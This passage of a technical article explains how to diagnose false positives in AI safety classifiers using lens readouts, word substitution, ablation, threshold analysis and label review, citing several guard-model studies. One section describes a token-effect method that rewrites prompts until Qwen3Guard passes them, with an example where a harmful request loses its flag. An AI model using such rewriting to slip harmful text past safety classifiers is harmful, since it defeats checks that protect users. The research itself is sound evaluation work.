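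Fomin proposes multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention when explaining a decision. If a feature contributes 1.5 to the margin and has a retention of 0.1, the explanation lists it as 0.15. This favours features that generalise, but it can mislead for false positives. If a shortcut caused the flag, it contributed the full 1.5, and the adjusted explanation would hide the cause. It would be better to keep the original contribution and mark the feature as unstable.

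Guard models can also be misled by text they are not supposed to judge. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe answer to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, and asked each guard to judge only the answer. Across 250 such pairs, the unsafe prompt raised the share of flagged answers by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 30.8 for WildGuard. A lens applied to one of these answers might well show harmful concepts, but those concepts could come from the prompt.

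### How much is due to the threshold or the label?

In Fomin's tests, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the share of harmless prompts flagged from 6.8 to 3.7 per cent. Slightly under half of the false positives at 0.5 therefore had a probability between the two thresholds. The change also reduced the share of jailbreaks caught from 71.2 to 59.5 per cent.

A single threshold may also suit some kinds of text better than others. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe flagged 17.4 per cent of the Enron emails but only 0.4 per cent of the prompts in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. The Enron emails account for about five in eight false positives in the harmless datasets. A threshold high enough for emails would require more evidence of harm than necessary in other kinds of text.

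Labels can also be wrong or debatable. Lek and colleagues used only the PHTest prompts that annotators had marked as harmless, and left out those marked as controversial. Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" category. A system with only "safe" and "unsafe" categories has to label such texts as one or the other, and a benchmark with a different policy will count some of these choices as errors.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from a dedicated text classifier. The classifier, also called GLiGuard, is a 300-million-parameter encoder that outputs a safety verdict and checks the text for 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. The paper compares the safety verdict alone with rules that flag a text whenever one of the other checks finds something.

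The rule based on kinds of harm raised the F1 score from 93.4 to 97.7 on a set of clearly unsafe prompts. But on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it lowered F1 from 73.0 to 69.0, and to 66.9 when the jailbreak checks could also cause a flag. These rules can only add flags, so they can't reduce the number of harmful texts caught, and any drop in F1 must come from additional false positives.

Zaratiana and colleagues say that the extra checks produce more false positives on ambiguous or borderline prompts. Some of these may be disputes about the label, because reasonable people can label a borderline text differently. By contrast, they report that the harm check sometimes reacted to surface cues in the deliberately harmless text in XSTest. They also list sensitivity to harmless trigger words as a problem for future work.

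A text can involve a harmful concept without being harmful, so a lens readout that shows such a concept is not a verdict on the text. GLiGuard's harm check is a trained classifier rather than a lens, but it also reports which harmful concepts are present. Letting those reports override the safety verdict caught more harmful texts on some benchmarks and produced more false positives on others.

To find out how many errors come from debatable labels, several people should judge the texts without knowing the classifier's decisions. They should also judge texts labeled harmless that the classifier passed, because re-examining only the false positives can lower the false-positive rate but never raise it, whatever the quality of the original labels.

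### What "kill" and "process" can reveal

In the running example, if the classifier is a decoder, the readout at "kill" can't distinguish between the five explanations. The state there is the same as in "How do I kill a person?", so a high rank for violence is consistent with all of them.

The readout at "process" is more informative. If the violence set ranks 6th there and the computing set 2,400th, the later context probably did not correct the meaning. If the violence set ranks 3,100th and the computing set 4th, the model has the right meaning available, and a dominant token or a shortcut is a more likely cause of the false positive. If both sets rank in the top ten, the readout doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

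The position that determines the label needs its own readout, because attention may have copied violence there directly from "kill" even though the state at "process" clearly represents computing. In an encoder, the readout at "kill" can also be informative, because the state there can contain information from "process". If violence ranks equally high at "kill" in the Python request and in the request about a person, the encoder may not have used the context at that position.

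None of these readouts shows whether the word "kill" caused the flag. Replacing it with "stop" tests this while keeping the meaning of the Python request almost unchanged. It's best to also make the same replacement in the request about a person. The table gives invented class margins, with a threshold of 0.

| | "a Python process" | "a person" |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill …" | 2 | 5 |
| "How do I stop …" | −4 | −1 |

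Replacing "kill" lowers the margin by 6 in both columns, so the word adds as much when its object is a program as when it is a person. This suggests that the classifier does not distinguish the two meanings. If "stop a Python process" had a margin of −1, the drop in the left column would be only 3. The context would then have halved the effect of "kill", but the text would still have been flagged.

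If the version with "stop" is also flagged, something else is causing the flag, perhaps "Python" or the form of the question. A single replacement can be misleading because "stop" is a more common word with many other uses. Repeating the test with "end", "close" and "quit" reduces this risk.

Replacing "kill" shows that the word matters but not how, because the flag would disappear whether the cause was an uncorrected meaning, a dominant token or a shortcut based on the word. The ablation test helps narrow down the cause. If removing the violence concept from the original request lowers the margin from 2 to about −4, the word probably acts through that concept. If the margin stays at 2 even after other copies of the concept are removed, a direct shortcut is more likely.

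Lek and colleagues automated a similar test with their reconstruction guard. They hid one token at a time and measured how far the unsafe score fell:

effect of token i = score with the token − score with the token hidden.

The guard then rewrote the tokens with the largest effects, and Qwen3Guard classified the new version. Measured effects were better than the guard's attention weights for finding the words that matter. With the smallest editing budget, 37.6 per cent of prompts were classified as safe when effects selected the tokens, compared with 21.3 per cent when attention weights did.

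However, a successful rewrite doesn't prove that the original flag was wrong. One rewrite removed the flag by changing a request for the best ways "to cause the end of the world" into a question about how "to understand the concept of the universe".

### Why the passed texts matter

Explaining false positives requires comparing the readouts of harmless texts that the classifier flagged with those of harmless texts it didn't flag. Suppose a researcher has 200 harmless prompts containing "kill", of which the classifier flags 40. In 36 of those 40, "violence" is among the top ten words in the readout at "kill". The researcher still needs to check the other 160 prompts in the same way, because "violence" may be just as common in their readouts.

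| Readout at "kill" | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence in the top ten | 36 | 144 |
| Violence not in the top ten | 4 | 16 |

In this invented example, the classifier flags 20 per cent of prompts whether or not they have the violence readout, so the readout doesn't help predict which prompts the classifier will flag. If violence were in the top ten for only 16 of the passed prompts, the classifier would flag 69 per cent of prompts with the readout and 3 per cent of those without it, and the readout would be well worth investigating.

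In a decoder, the readout at "kill" is the same for "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a mosquito?" If the classifier flags only the first, the difference must come from later token positions.

This problem occurred with Doda's probe, which typically gave harmless XSTest prompts a very high score somewhere in the text, even though it passed most of them at the last token. The token-by-token examples published by He and colleagues don't show how often similar peaks occur in harmless texts that every probe passes, because at least one probe had flagged each harmless text they include.

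The passed texts should match the flagged ones in alarming words, length and format. Including harmful texts that the classifier correctly flags also helps. If a false positive has the same readout and margin as these harmful texts, its label is worth rechecking. If its readout resembles those of the passed texts and its margin is barely above the threshold, the threshold is the more likely cause.

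A search through many combinations of layer, token position and concept set will find some that match the flags by chance, so the researcher should choose all three using one group of texts and then predict the flags on another. Even a readout that predicts flags on new texts may only be correlated with their cause, so the concept still has to pass the ablation test.
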